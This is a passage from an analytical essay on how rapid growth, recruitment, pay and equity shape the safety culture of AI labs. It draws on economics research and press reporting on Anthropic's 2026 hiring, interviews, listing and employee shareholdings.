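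A lab can therefore have a serious retention problem for years without much visible effect. If it stopped growing with 37% of its staff committed, that share would fall to about 25% after five years and 19% after ten. The overall quit rate would also fall, from about 11% toward 7%, because fewer of the people likely to leave would remain. A manager who watched only the quit rate would think morale was improving. While it is still growing, the lab needs to find out who is quitting.

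Differences in quit rates can also help the founders. If the rates were reversed, with uncommitted people quitting four times as often as committed people, the committed share would be about 43% during yearly doubling and 73% once growth stopped. Schneider's prediction that misfits leave implies that exits help the founders while committed people are the majority, but hurt them once committed people are a minority and so become the misfits. Growth that puts committed people in the minority could therefore lead to further declines in their share, which would become large only after growth had slowed.

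### Degrees of commitment

Real commitment comes in degrees. One way to measure it is the share of a year's pay a person would give up to stop a dangerous launch. At one hypothetical lab with ten employees, four would give up 50% and the other six nothing. At a second lab of the same size, all ten would give up 20%. The average is 20% at both labs, but if "committed" means willing to give up at least 25%, then 40% of employees at the first lab are committed and none at the second are.

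Even with this complication, the same equation holds if p is the average level of commitment among staff and s is the average among hires, so the staff's average still moves toward the hires'. But the average doesn't show how people with different views affect one another. *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, by Carroll and Harrison, models a group in which every member influences every other, and the strength of each tie changes with how similar the two people are. Newcomers who resemble each other may therefore learn mostly from each other.

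People who differ a lot may push each other further apart. In *Cultural Integration and Differentiation in Groups and Organizations*, Mäs, Flache and Kitts simulate opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. When people only attract one another, a group tends toward agreement. The researchers then let people move away from colleagues whose views they find too distant, which at the strongest setting means more than half the scale apart. Groups that start with very different opinions tend to split into two extreme camps, while groups that start fairly similar still converge.

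If real labs behave like this, a founder should worry about how far newcomers' views on safety are from those of existing staff, as well as about the newcomers' average view. A lab that hires many moderately cautious people may absorb them, but one that opens a large sales office whose staff think the safety team is ridiculous may end up with two hostile cultures. Both sides may then grow more extreme.

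### Leaders, early staff and key posts

The equation counts every employee equally, which is unrealistic because early employees would likely have more influence. Emery (2014), in *Opinion transmission in organizations*, simulates how a shared opinion might persist despite turnover, using a hierarchy based on length of service. But seniority alone preserves little of the founders' influence in a lab that doubles in size every year. Suppose each member of the original staff has six times the influence of someone in their first year, with everyone else in between according to length of service. After five years, the original staff would have about 6% of the influence, compared with under 2% of the headcount.

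Leaders can make a bigger difference. *Corporate Culture and Organizational Fragility* (2023) models the strength of a culture as a starting level plus a weighted average of workers' efforts to maintain it, and notes that managers may have greater weight. If leaders have half the weight at the doubling lab and 90% of them are committed, against 40% of other staff, the weighted share of committed staff is 65%. A visitor who judged the lab by its leaders' behavior would think it much more cautious than a survey of employees would suggest.

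In the same model, growth can also weaken the incentive to maintain the culture. Each worker has to put in the effort personally, but in a very large firm one ordinary worker has almost no effect on the culture. If everyone has equal weight, one person accounts for 1% of the culture at a lab of 100 and about 0.03% at a lab of 3,200. An engineer who would once have spent an afternoon explaining to a new colleague why a test matters might reasonably decide it is no longer worth the time. The culture could weaken this way even if the share of committed workers never fell.

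Leaders also have to be replaced. Suppose the leadership group grows by 20% a year, loses 5% of its members a year, and fills every opening from the staff without regard to their views on safety. If 40% of the staff are committed, the committed share of the leadership would fall from 90% to about 56% in five years. The same process lowers the committed share of the staff, but faster. Founders can prevent the decline among leaders by promoting committed people. A large lab with 1,310 committed employees should be able to find 100 for senior posts, provided the founders can tell who they are.

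A small group can sometimes set the norm for everyone. In the experiment in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, players could leave or merge groups. Small seed groups formed and seemed to establish a norm of maximum effort, and players who doubted it at first eventually followed. This is encouraging for a committed minority, but it was another game in which everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, so a player who expects the others to try hard gains by trying hard too. A salesperson whose bonus depends on an early launch has no such reason to join the cautious side.

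Control of key posts depends less on persuasion. Suppose the 3,200-person lab, where 41% of staff are committed, picks five people at random to review each launch. Suppose also that committed reviewers always vote to stop a dangerous launch and the others never do. If any one reviewer can stop a launch, the panel has about a 93% chance of stopping a dangerous one. If stopping it takes a majority, the chance is about 33%. A majority vote would protect as well as the single veto only if nearly 80% of the staff were committed.

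## What pay and equity do to who joins and who stays

A lab can fill its key posts with committed people only if such people apply and stay, and pay affects both. Economists distinguish pay's incentive effect, which changes how people behave, from its sorting effect, which changes who wants the job.

### Faster installers at Safelite

The economist Edward Lazear measured how pay changed both installers' effort and who worked at Safelite, an American company that replaces car windows. In 1994 and 1995, its new managers moved installers from hourly wages to a payment for each window. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) found that average output rose by about 36%. More than half of the gain came from installers doing more work than before. The rest came from changes in who worked there, because the best installers quit less often and Safelite could hire better ones. The version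 Lazear published in 2000 puts the gain at 44%, about half of it from incentives.

A researcher can separate the effects by comparing the same installer's output under both kinds of pay. That comparison leaves out everyone who joined or quit, so the rest of the company's gain must come from changes in the workforce.

When Safelite paid hourly wages, a very fast installer earned no more than a barely adequate one and could often earn more elsewhere. Piece rates gave fast installers a reason to join and stay. Slow installers had no new reason to leave, because Safelite guaranteed them roughly their old wage.

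Safelite's piece rates attracted people who could fit glass quickly, which was what the company counted. An AI lab can count launches far more easily than accidents that didn't happen, so performance pay there would probably attract people who launch quickly. Lazear noted that hourly pay may bring better quality, and he didn't conclude that every firm should use piece rates. Speed at fitting glass is also an ability, so his study doesn't show whether money attracts people with different values.

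### What a mission is worth in wages

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak model workers' values directly. An employer needs a worker for a project that will either succeed or fail. The worker chooses an effort level e, which is also the chance of success and lowers her utility by e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer, who then pays her a bonus b. A motivated worker also gets satisfaction θ from success if she shares the employer's mission.

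She chooses e to maximize e(b + θ) − e²/2, which gives

e = b + θ

Money and satisfaction are perfect substitutes. If the worker has no good alternative job, the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2, where π is the value the employer places on success and θ is the value the worker places on it. If the worker values success more than the employer does, the best bonus is zero.

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. An unmotivated worker gets a bonus of 0.3 for success and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker with θ = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time. Leaving out any fixed wage, the employer's expected gain is 0.09 from the first worker and 0.16 from the second. A mission-driven employer can therefore pay a smaller bonus and still get more effort, as long as its staff share its goals.

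Competition reduces this advantage. If profit-seeking firms are short of staff and bid the bonus up to 0.7, the mission-driven employer has to offer 0.5 to keep the same worker, and its expected gain falls to 0.07. It still pays less than its rivals, but only by 0.2, the value she places on the mission. Besley and Ghatak cite research on American hospitals that fits this pattern. As managed care increased competition, nonprofit hospitals tied top managers' pay more closely to economic performance.

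In Besley and Ghatak's model, paying more than necessary doesn't worsen the match between workers and employers, because they assume that employers can see exactly how motivated each worker is. Real labs can't, so for them a lower bonus also screens out unmotivated workers. If the lab offers 0.5 and a rival offers 0.7, only people who value the lab's mission at 0.2 or more will accept the lab's offer. If the lab matches the 0.7, unmotivated workers have no reason to prefer the rival, and if it pays more, they will prefer the lab. It must then rely on interviews to find the committed applicants, who may be a small minority of the pool.

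A pay cut is a crude filter, though. It also turns away committed people who have debts or children to support, and it lets in people who are attached to the lab for reasons other than safety, such as the chance to work on the most advanced models.

Besley and Ghatak's later paper, *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), lets rewards affect how many people are motivated to begin with. In its model, a population ends up with either everyone motivated or nobody, depending on where it starts, and a more productive economy is more likely to end up with nobody motivated. The model describes a whole society, but it gives some reason to doubt that a rich lab could count on a steady supply of motivated applicants.

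### Three field experiments

In Uganda, advertising higher earnings attracted less public-spirited people. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting part-time health promoters in 315 rural communities. Promoters visit households, give health advice, and keep the profit on the soap, salt and medicine they sell. Because their earnings varied widely, Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, could truthfully advertise the same job in three ways without changing what BRAC paid. Leaflets gave the highest, average or lowest monthly earnings of existing promoters, about $59, $9 and $2 respectively.

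The highest advertised earnings figure drew about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by a network of researchers who run field experiments on poverty. But women who had volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure, while women who had never volunteered were three times as likely to apply. When Deserranno asked the 301 promoters BRAC hired to donate privately to a health charity, those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the lowest.

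Over two years, the high-pay recruits were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit. Disappointment must be part of the reason, because most never earned what the leaflet had led them to expect. But when Deserranno controlled for differences in public spirit, the gap shrank by 40% and was no longer statistically significant. The low-pay recruits did more checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and BRAC rated their work more highly. J-PAL reports that BRAC's recruiting now stresses the voluntary side of the job and plays down the money.

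*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from Zambia, where the government was creating a new community health job. Recruitment posters stressed the possibility of a career in the health service in half of 48 districts and serving the community in the other half. Applicants in the career districts had better exam scores (24.8 against 23.3). They scored lower on prosociality, the desire to help others (2.34 against 2.51), but chance could easily have produced that gap.

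Local panels then chose two people for each health post. The recruits in both groups scored 2.55 on prosociality, and the career recruits still had better exam scores. Over the next 18 months, the career recruits made 29% more household visits, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25% in the areas they served. All the recruits had trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so the researchers attribute the difference to the kind of people the posters attracted.

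Researchers in Mexico varied the salary when the federal government recruited 350 development agents for poor and often violent areas. The government advertised 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at 41 others. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, the higher salary attracted applicants who scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on IQ and 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, concluded that higher pay had not attracted less motivated people. The study did not measure how well the agents did the job.

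### Why the results differ

The leaflet in Uganda also affected what people thought the job was. BRAC and the position were both new to these villages. In a separate experiment with about 6,800 women, 47% of those who saw the highest pay figure thought promoters worked mainly for private goals such as earning money, compared with 40% of those who saw the lowest. Deserranno argues that higher pay for a familiar job would attract people who want money without putting off people who want to help. Applicants to a famous AI lab already know a good deal about it, so they probably infer less about the work from a high salary. A new lab, or a new safety team whose purpose is still unclear, is closer to BRAC's position in these villages.

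The experiments also differed in how much money was at stake and how they measured motivation. The highest figure in Uganda was nearly 29 times the lowest, while the higher Mexican salary was a third more than the lower one. Deserranno observed people giving away their own money. The Mexican applicants answered questions in an exam for a job they wanted, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their public spirit. The Zambian measure also relied on what applicants said about themselves.

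For a founder, the most useful explanation is that the people an employer hires differ from the people who apply. Ashraf and colleagues reason that a very able person has good alternatives, so she will apply for a rural health job only if she cares about the work. A less able person may apply because it is the best job she can get. Career prospects attract more of both. The Zambian selection panels gave most weight to ability. Being among the top three local candidates in exam scores raised a person's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, while being in the top three for prosociality raised it by only 3 to 7. The panels therefore hired mostly people who were both able and caring. If they had picked applicants at random, the people recruited with career prospects would have been somewhat less prosocial than the other recruits (2.46 against 2.54).

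BRAC favored candidates who cared about the community, yet its high-pay recruits were still less public-spirited because many of the most public-spirited women hadn't applied. So even if an employer can screen out the additional applicants who don't care, it can't make up for the committed people who don't apply.

The Zambian result may not carry over to a frontier AI developer, because it depends on able people having better-paid alternatives. The health workers started on $290 a month, while a new nurse earned $530. If a lab pays as well as any other employer, an able engineer may join because it is her best offer. Her decision is then much weaker evidence of her motives than the Zambian applicants' decisions were of theirs. The experiment also isn't a direct test of high pay, because the posters varied career prospects rather than salary.

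Another limitation of all three experiments is that they study jobs in which a motivated person helps by doing more. Safety sometimes requires people to do less, or to do it later. An engineer who is eager to cure diseases with AI would probably score very high on prosociality, but might also want to launch a risky model as soon as possible.

Another experiment, with agricultural extension workers in Sierra Leone, suggests that employers can expect too much from recruitment. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues report "no good news" from their attempt to improve recruitment. Community monitoring and financial incentives did matter, and did little to crowd out other motives.

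### Who accepts shares instead of cash

The value of equity, unlike that of a salary, depends on what a person expects to happen to the company, so offering equity sorts people by their expectations. Lazear (2003), in *Output-Based Pay*, gives the example of a pajama manufacturer that is considering making lingerie. The owners don't know the lingerie market, and a manager who does assures them that the new line would be profitable. If they offer him his usual wage plus even a tiny share of any profit or loss, he expects to gain by accepting only if he believes what he told them.

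Suppose a lab offers a candidate $300,000 a year in cash plus shares worth $500,000 at today's price, while a rival offers $700,000 in cash. A candidate who expects the shares to double will value the lab's offer at $1.3 million, while one who expects them to halve will value it at $550,000 and go to the rival. If the lab makes many such offers, most of its staff will eventually be people who expect its valuation to rise.

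Paying staff in shares probably works against a safety culture, though perhaps not strongly. A person who expects strict regulation, or thinks the lab should delay its products, has reason to expect a lower valuation. But a person who thinks AI will become extremely powerful may expect both enormous profits and serious danger, so some of the people who worry most could be happy to take the shares.

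Lazear's evidence shows which firms use this kind of pay and which employees get it. It is more common in new firms, in technical industries and among senior staff, which fits his theory better than it fits the usual incentive explanation. He thought the theory suited start-ups better than large, established companies. His evidence does not measure what employees believe about risk.

### What a stake in the valuation changes

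Employees who hold shares gain when the company's valuation rises, but each one often has little incentive to try to raise it. Lazear argues that this incentive may be trivial in a firm with many employees, because each person gets such a small part of the value she adds. An engineer with $10 million of shares in a $1 trillion company owns 0.001% of it. If she skipped a test and the earlier launch added $100 million to the company's value, she would gain $1,000, which is hardly enough to risk her job for.

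A public warning is different, because one person can affect the whole valuation. If her warning cut the valuation by 10%, she would lose $1 million. If the staff together owned a fifth of the company, they would lose $20 billion, and she might have to keep working with them. So equity may not make ordinary work much more careless, but it may give people a strong reason to keep quiet about the worst problems.

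Owning shares gives staff a reason to prevent accidents, but not to prevent harm that never affects the share price or that comes after they sell.

Options reward risk more than shares do. Suppose an employee has an option to buy a share at $100, today's price. A careful launch would leave the price at $100, while a hurried one is equally likely to move it to $160 or $40. A shareholder has $100 on average either way. The option holder gets nothing from the careful launch but an average of $30 from the hurried one, because she can decline to buy if the price falls.

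Wowak, Mannor and Wowak reported in 2015 that companies whose chief executives received more option pay were more likely to have product safety problems. The relationship was weaker when the chief executive was a founder, which is mildly encouraging for founder-led labs. The finding is only a correlation, and it may not extend to engineers, who can do far less than a chief executive to move the share price.

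### Waiting for shares to vest

An employee who receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years gives up $3 million if she quits after one year. If the share price has tripled by then, she gives up $9 million. Unvested shares therefore give employees the strongest reason to stay at the companies whose share prices have risen most, which are often the ones that have grown fastest.

Vesting can help a safety culture by slowing the loss of experienced staff who could teach newcomers. It would keep a committed employee who is tired or has a slightly better offer from a rival. But a safety-committed person is by definition willing to give up pay. If managers start to cut corners, she may leave despite the $9 million, while a mildly uneasy colleague waits for his shares to vest. Vesting could then widen the difference in exit rates between committed and uncommitted staff when committed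 staff are most needed. It also weakens the part of Schneider's model in which people who don't fit leave, because some of them will stay until their shares vest and may interview applicants in the meantime.

There is no direct evidence here on how vesting affects a culture. Lazear accepts that unvested options retain workers, but doubts that this explains why firms use them, since any deferred pay would do the same. Other economists reply that options are useful because their value tends to rise when rivals are also offering more pay. Neither side considers whether the workers who stay are the careful ones.

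In the Ugandan experiment, people who came expecting high earnings were more likely to leave when those earnings didn't arrive. A collapse in a lab's share price might similarly drive out people who had joined for the equity, leaving a higher proportion of committed staff. That would help only if the lab didn't respond to the collapse by cutting its testing.

### Cashing out and going public

When employees can sell their shares, they have less reason to stay or to keep quiet. An engineer with $5 million in the bank can resign over a launch, work for a charity, or object in a meeting without worrying about money. People who don't care about safety gain the same freedom, so the effect on the culture depends on who uses it. Those who came for the money may leave once they have it. Those who remain presumably like the work, whether because they want to make AI safe or because they enjoy building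 it.

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) provides the best evidence on departures after a listing. Bernstein compared American companies that listed on the stock market with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. Weaker companies might be more likely to withdraw, so to isolate the effect of listing he used Nasdaq movements shortly after each filing, which influenced whether a company went ahead but had little to do with its research. Listing led skilled inventors to leave, and the inventors who stayed produced less valuable patents. Companies that listed also attracted new inventors and bought innovations from outside.

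A lab might worry that the people who leave will be the early staff who know why its safety practices exist. But Bernstein studied inventors and patents. An inventor may leave because she has become rich or because managers now want less risky, more commercial projects. If wealth is the cause, a lab could expect similar departures after a large tender offer, even while it was still private.

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales come closer to measuring culture in *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015). They used surveys that asked employees whether managers' actions matched their words and whether managers were honest and ethical. Companies did better when employees rated managers highly on these points, but the values companies proclaimed publicly appeared to make no difference. Employees of listed companies rated their managers' integrity lower than employees of private companies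 did.

That is a bad sign for a lab about to list, but it is far from proof that listing damages integrity. Listed and private companies differ in many other ways, and companies that choose to list may already have had less trusted managers. The surveys came from an organization that ranks good workplaces, so the companies in them are probably not typical. Honest managers can also be reckless, for example by saying openly that they will launch first and fix problems later, and then doing so.

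### The case for paying well

A founder could accept all these dangers and still pay as much as possible. In Mexico, the higher salary raised the share of people who accepted a job offer from 43% to 58% and largely removed candidates' reluctance to work far from home. A safety-minded lab that offered only modest pay might be left with sincere staff who couldn't build competitive models or understand their risks.

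When a researcher joins the lab, its rivals can't hire her. How much this helps the lab depends on whom they would hire instead. If she would have added ten units to a rival's progress and the next-best candidate adds eight, the lab has reduced the rival's progress by only two units. The benefit is largest when talent is very scarce. Lazear makes a similar point in a footnote: a firm may gain by retaining workers to keep out competitors, although society doesn't. A safety-minded founder would reply that society does gain if the competitors would be careless. That may be true, but almost any founder, including a mistaken one, can believe it of their own lab.

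The argument also works better for some posts than for others. A chip engineer who never thinks about catastrophe may do little harm to a lab's safety decisions and a lot of good for its position. The same indifference in a launch reviewer could be disastrous. It would therefore make sense for a lab to pay the engineer the market rate, however high, but look much harder for evidence of commitment in the reviewer, even if this means rejecting some very able people.

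Wealth could make that reviewer more independent, since she can afford to lose her job. It also makes her commitment harder to judge. Giving up a year's salary is much weaker evidence of commitment from someone with $20 million than from someone who needs the money. Her wealth makes her independent only to the extent that it is no longer in the lab's shares, because a reviewer whose wealth is still in shares has more to lose from stopping a launch than one who has no shares.

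Lazear's objection to using options for retention suggests a way around this. He points out that a firm could put a government bond in escrow and hand it over if the employee stays for the agreed time. The bond would give her as much reason to stay as unvested options of the same value, but it would be worth the same whether or not she stopped the launch.

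## How Anthropic and its rivals hire, grow and pay

Anthropic is the best real case for studying these problems, because it has tried to hire people who believe in its mission while more than doubling in size each year and paying them heavily in shares. Most of the evidence comes from the company, journalists or former employees. It is fairly good evidence of what Anthropic does, but much weaker evidence of whether those practices work.

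### From forty people to 5,300

Seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of the first employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a charitable movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others and whose followers came to believe that the world was badly neglecting the dangers of AI. The number of founders depends on a legal definition. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Benjamin Mann has been there from the start and that people often call him a co-founder, but he has no say over the founders' controlling share.

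In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026), a junior employee there in late 2022, recalls about forty people on two floors of a San Francisco office building. Someone said at lunch that they were all there because they worried about x-risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A colleague replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the subject changed.

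The pause suggests that worry was the norm, but even at forty people not everyone shared it. Vendrov also remembers that by November 2022 the company was pursuing "boring use cases" such as automated customer support, because revenue would help it raise money and train bigger models. If he is right, Anthropic's commercial strategy came from its founders rather than from people it hired later. But he was recalling events from about four years earlier, and he warns that he remembers the emotional moments best.

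Press reports disagree about how many people Anthropic employed by the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) gave 3,500, and two weeks later *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore) gave more than 2,500. Both figures seem to be out of date. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), an account of the company's regulatory filings, puts the number at about 5,300 on September 30. Outside estimates in Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* put the company past 2,500 employees a year earlier and past 3,500 at the start of 2026.

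Other developers were growing quickly too. The Information, a technology news site, reported headcounts for several of them in 2023, including Cohere, a smaller developer of language models. The last column of the table shows the minimum share of staff who were new, which is the share if nobody quit.

| Developer | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Growth | New staff, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 253% | 72% |
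| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | 105% | 51% |
| Cohere | 150 | 275 | 83% | 45% |

A company that more than doubles its staff in a year has a median tenure of less than a year, because over half its employees joined in that time. Anthropic was still growing that fast in 2026. Revelio estimates that it had 2,467 employees in the third quarter of 2025, so at least 53% of the 5,300 people there a year later were new. Interpolating between Revelio's quarterly figures gives a median tenure of about eleven months at most.

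The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). For that to be right, about 15% of the people who worked there at the end of 2025 would have had to leave by September 2026. That is possible, but outsiders don't know the quit rate, so "under a year" is safer.

Revelio's count of 729 Anthropic employees at the end of 2023 is more than double the 300 that The Information reported. If Revelio also overestimated headcount in 2025, Anthropic has grown even faster since then and its median tenure is even shorter.

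In the simple model of hiring and quitting, if 10% of staff quit each year, growth of 115% closes about 58% of the gap between the safety-committed share of staff and that of new hires in one year. The forty people Vendrov met would be less than 1% of the workforce now, even if all of them had stayed. They may still matter as leaders or teachers, but the safety-committed share of Anthropic's staff now depends mostly on whom it hired in 2025 and 2026.

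### More salespeople and fewer junior engineers

Many of the new jobs are in sales. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles over about a year. OpenAI's share rose from 18% to 28%, so the change probably has more to do with growing revenue than with Anthropic itself. In November 2026 Fore counted more than 600 openings at Anthropic, including about 120 in sales, over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 50 in security.

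Job postings are an imperfect guide to a workforce because, as Epoch AI points out, one posting may lead to ten hires or none. But if salespeople worry less about catastrophe than researchers do, hiring more of them lowers the company's average level of concern, however carefully it chooses them. That matters most if salespeople gain influence over launch dates.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that junior technical positions had come to make up a smaller share of the company's hiring. Hiring managers increasingly looked for autonomy and judgment, and put relatively less weight on technical expertise. These changes came as employees handed more work to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

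Hiring experienced people could both help and harm the culture. Interviewers can examine their record, including how they behaved when an earlier employer took risks. But they bring habits from that employer, which may be harder to change than a new graduate's. Van den Steen's theory implies that the more important employees' decisions become, the harder managers will look for people who agree with them, so a company that tries to hire for good judgment may end up hiring people who share its managers' opinions.

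The agents also make it harder for people to notice problems. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An engineer who would report an odd test result can't do so if she never reads the page it is on.

### Asking candidates about worthless stock

In August 2026, *Scoop* reported that Anthropic was asking job candidates about money and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that people were joining for the wrong reasons (Mills, 2026). According to Fore, interviewers ask how candidates would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. They ask this in a "culture interview", which is separate from the tests of technical skill.

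The question is useful in that it sets money directly against safety. It could identify a candidate who has never thought about the conflict, or one who wants the job for the shares and hasn't prepared. But the answer the company wants is obvious, and anyone who follows the news has known about the question since August. Candidates are also describing how they would feel, which is weak evidence of what they would do.

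Candidates have strong reasons to prepare. Fore found advertised base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade, before any equity. Some candidates reportedly pay more than $4,000 for private coaching, about 1% of the lowest salary. In the earlier invented example, coaching cut the committed share of hires from 40% to 25%. Nobody has published Anthropic's real pass rates or said how many candidates use coaches.

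The question could even favor the wrong people. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing workplaces, that they had been honest and said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. They wanted to do good while building a business that could last. This seems a sensible answer, since few people would be happy to lose their savings. If interviewers mark it down, they will tend to select people who hide what they think, who are poorly suited to a safety culture. If they reward the candor, the question might work well as a test of honesty. Outsiders don't know which they do.

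In 2025, Meta made very large offers to researchers at several AI companies. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match them because that would have been unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and he said employees were staying anyway. Engineers who turned Meta down appeared to be giving up money for the mission, which is better evidence of commitment than an answer in an interview.

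An engineer who only wanted to be rich might also have turned down a higher offer to stay at Anthropic. In 2026, Anthropic's employees held options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and investors paid $83 a share in the listing. Anyone who foresaw even part of that rise had a strong financial reason to stay. Refusing a higher offer is strong evidence of commitment only if the person didn't expect the shares to make up the difference.

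A long record of safety work is harder to fake than interview answers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes spending nearly seven years at a grant-making organization, much of it investigating the risks of advanced AI, before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. So at least some people with a clear commitment to safety were still joining when the company had about 3,000 employees, but there can't be enough people with such records to fill thousands of jobs.

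*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies* (Fore, 2026) quotes a post in which Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. This could push rivals to copy the practice, which would do some good whatever the recruits' real motives were. The post is weaker as evidence of those motives, because new hires have good reason to tell the chief executive that they admire how he runs the company.

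### Promises to give the shares away

Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have also promised to donate much of their equity. Each of the seven founders has pledged 80%, although Gerut (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that the pledges aren't legally binding. Fore (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that each founder's stake is worth about $19.9 billion at the listing price, so a founder who kept the promise would still have about $4 billion.

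The pledge is decent evidence that the founders care about more than their own wealth. It is much weaker evidence that they would sacrifice the company's value for safety, because the same amount of money is still at stake. If a founder's shares gain $1 billion, $800 million goes to charity. A founder who believes the charities will save lives, or pay for safety research, could want a high valuation even more than a selfish founder would. Gerut also notes that the founders can keep control of the company even if they give their wealth away.

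Early recruits heard about such pledges before they joined. Vendrov says a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. He wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer, and he said yes. Such a request does a poor job of separating committed candidates from others, because someone who wants the job will agree, particularly when the shares may never be worth anything and the donation is years away.

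The company's current scheme is cleverer, at least in principle. Anthropic offers to match employees' donations of equity one for one, up to 25% of their grant, according to its recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world*. If a recruit with $4 million of shares gives away $1 million, the company gives another $1 million, which is worth something to her only if she cares about the charity. Anthropic can therefore improve its terms for people who want to donate without making the job more attractive to everyone else, which an ordinary pay rise can't do.

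The company would learn more from the scheme than from the interview, because employees who donate actually give up money. But it would learn this only after hiring them. A generous employee may also be incautious, for example by hurrying to launch a model that could help cure diseases.

### Who holds the $232 billion

The reported average is about $44 million per employee, but the distribution is very uneven. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) reports an estimate by Hill, an investment firm, that 598 employees other than the founders, about 11% of the workforce, held at least $100 million. According to Cameron, the same firm estimated that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million. If these estimates are right, a typical employee has roughly $10 million.

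Employees' outstanding options and restricted stock units are worth about $232 billion at $83 a share. The stock units account for about $85 billion of that, or 37%, and require employees to stay for a certain time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that none of the units had yet met this condition. Under the lock-up, Fore says, staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

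At least the options probably don't encourage gambling. An option to buy at $2.91 when the shares trade at $83 is worth about $80, and it loses about half its value if the share price halves. Its holder therefore stands to lose almost as much as a shareholder does. Options that Anthropic grants to new recruits at current prices would reward risk more.

Kedrosky pointed out this difference between early and recent staff. Someone who joined in 2022 may have enough money to object to a launch without fear of losing her job. Someone who joined in the summer of 2026 received equity at a much higher price, has had little time to vest it, and will become as rich as her colleagues only if the valuation keeps rising. Recent recruits, who have had the least time to learn the company's habits, are the majority, so the most financially independent employees are probably a small and shrinking share of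 the staff.

Unusually, all seven founders, including the chief executive, receive equal compensation, and each holds about 1.4% of the company. Gerut contrasts this with SpaceX, which gave Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares before its own listing in 2026, in awards partly tied to its market value. The Amodeis' recent stock awards vest every quarter for as long as they stay. Like any shareholder, they gain if the valuation rises, but they don't lose an entire award if the company misses a target, which should make a delay less painful. Equal pay also means no founder can earn more than the others by pushing for faster launches, although any founder who thinks speed is right still has reason to push for it.

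### An hour every two weeks

Anthropic also tries to teach its values to the people it selects. Amodei said in a February 2026 podcast interview that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure the culture is good. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that every two weeks Amodei speaks to the company for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on topics ranging from product strategy to geopolitics. Amodei says a large fraction of the staff attend, in person or online. Between talks, he answers employees' questions and posts his thoughts on the company's Slack.

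Talks and memos suit a fast-growing company because they reach 5,000 people as easily as 50, but personal teaching is harder to scale. At least 2,833 people joined Anthropic in the year to September 2026, and at most 2,467 employees had been there longer, so each experienced employee would have had to teach more than one newcomer on average. In Snihur and Zott's research, staff learned from founders through mentoring and imitation, but most of Anthropic's employees can rarely see a founder at work.

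When the company was small, the founders could correct people directly. Vendrov recalls that the day after a sushi chef served dinner in the office, a co-founder posted that it had made him uncomfortable. "We're not here to get rich and eat caviar," he wrote, adding that he would prefer rice and beans. Everyone at a company of about forty would have noticed. The same point would be difficult to make now that hundreds of employees are worth over $100 million.

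Amodei spends a third of his time on culture, which shows that he takes the problem seriously, and Chatman's study of auditors suggests that vigorous socialization does shift recruits' values. But he wouldn't need to spend that much time on the culture if it could sustain itself. He still renews it every fortnight, so, as with the semiconductor firms whose founders stayed, it is not yet an imprint that lasts without its founder.

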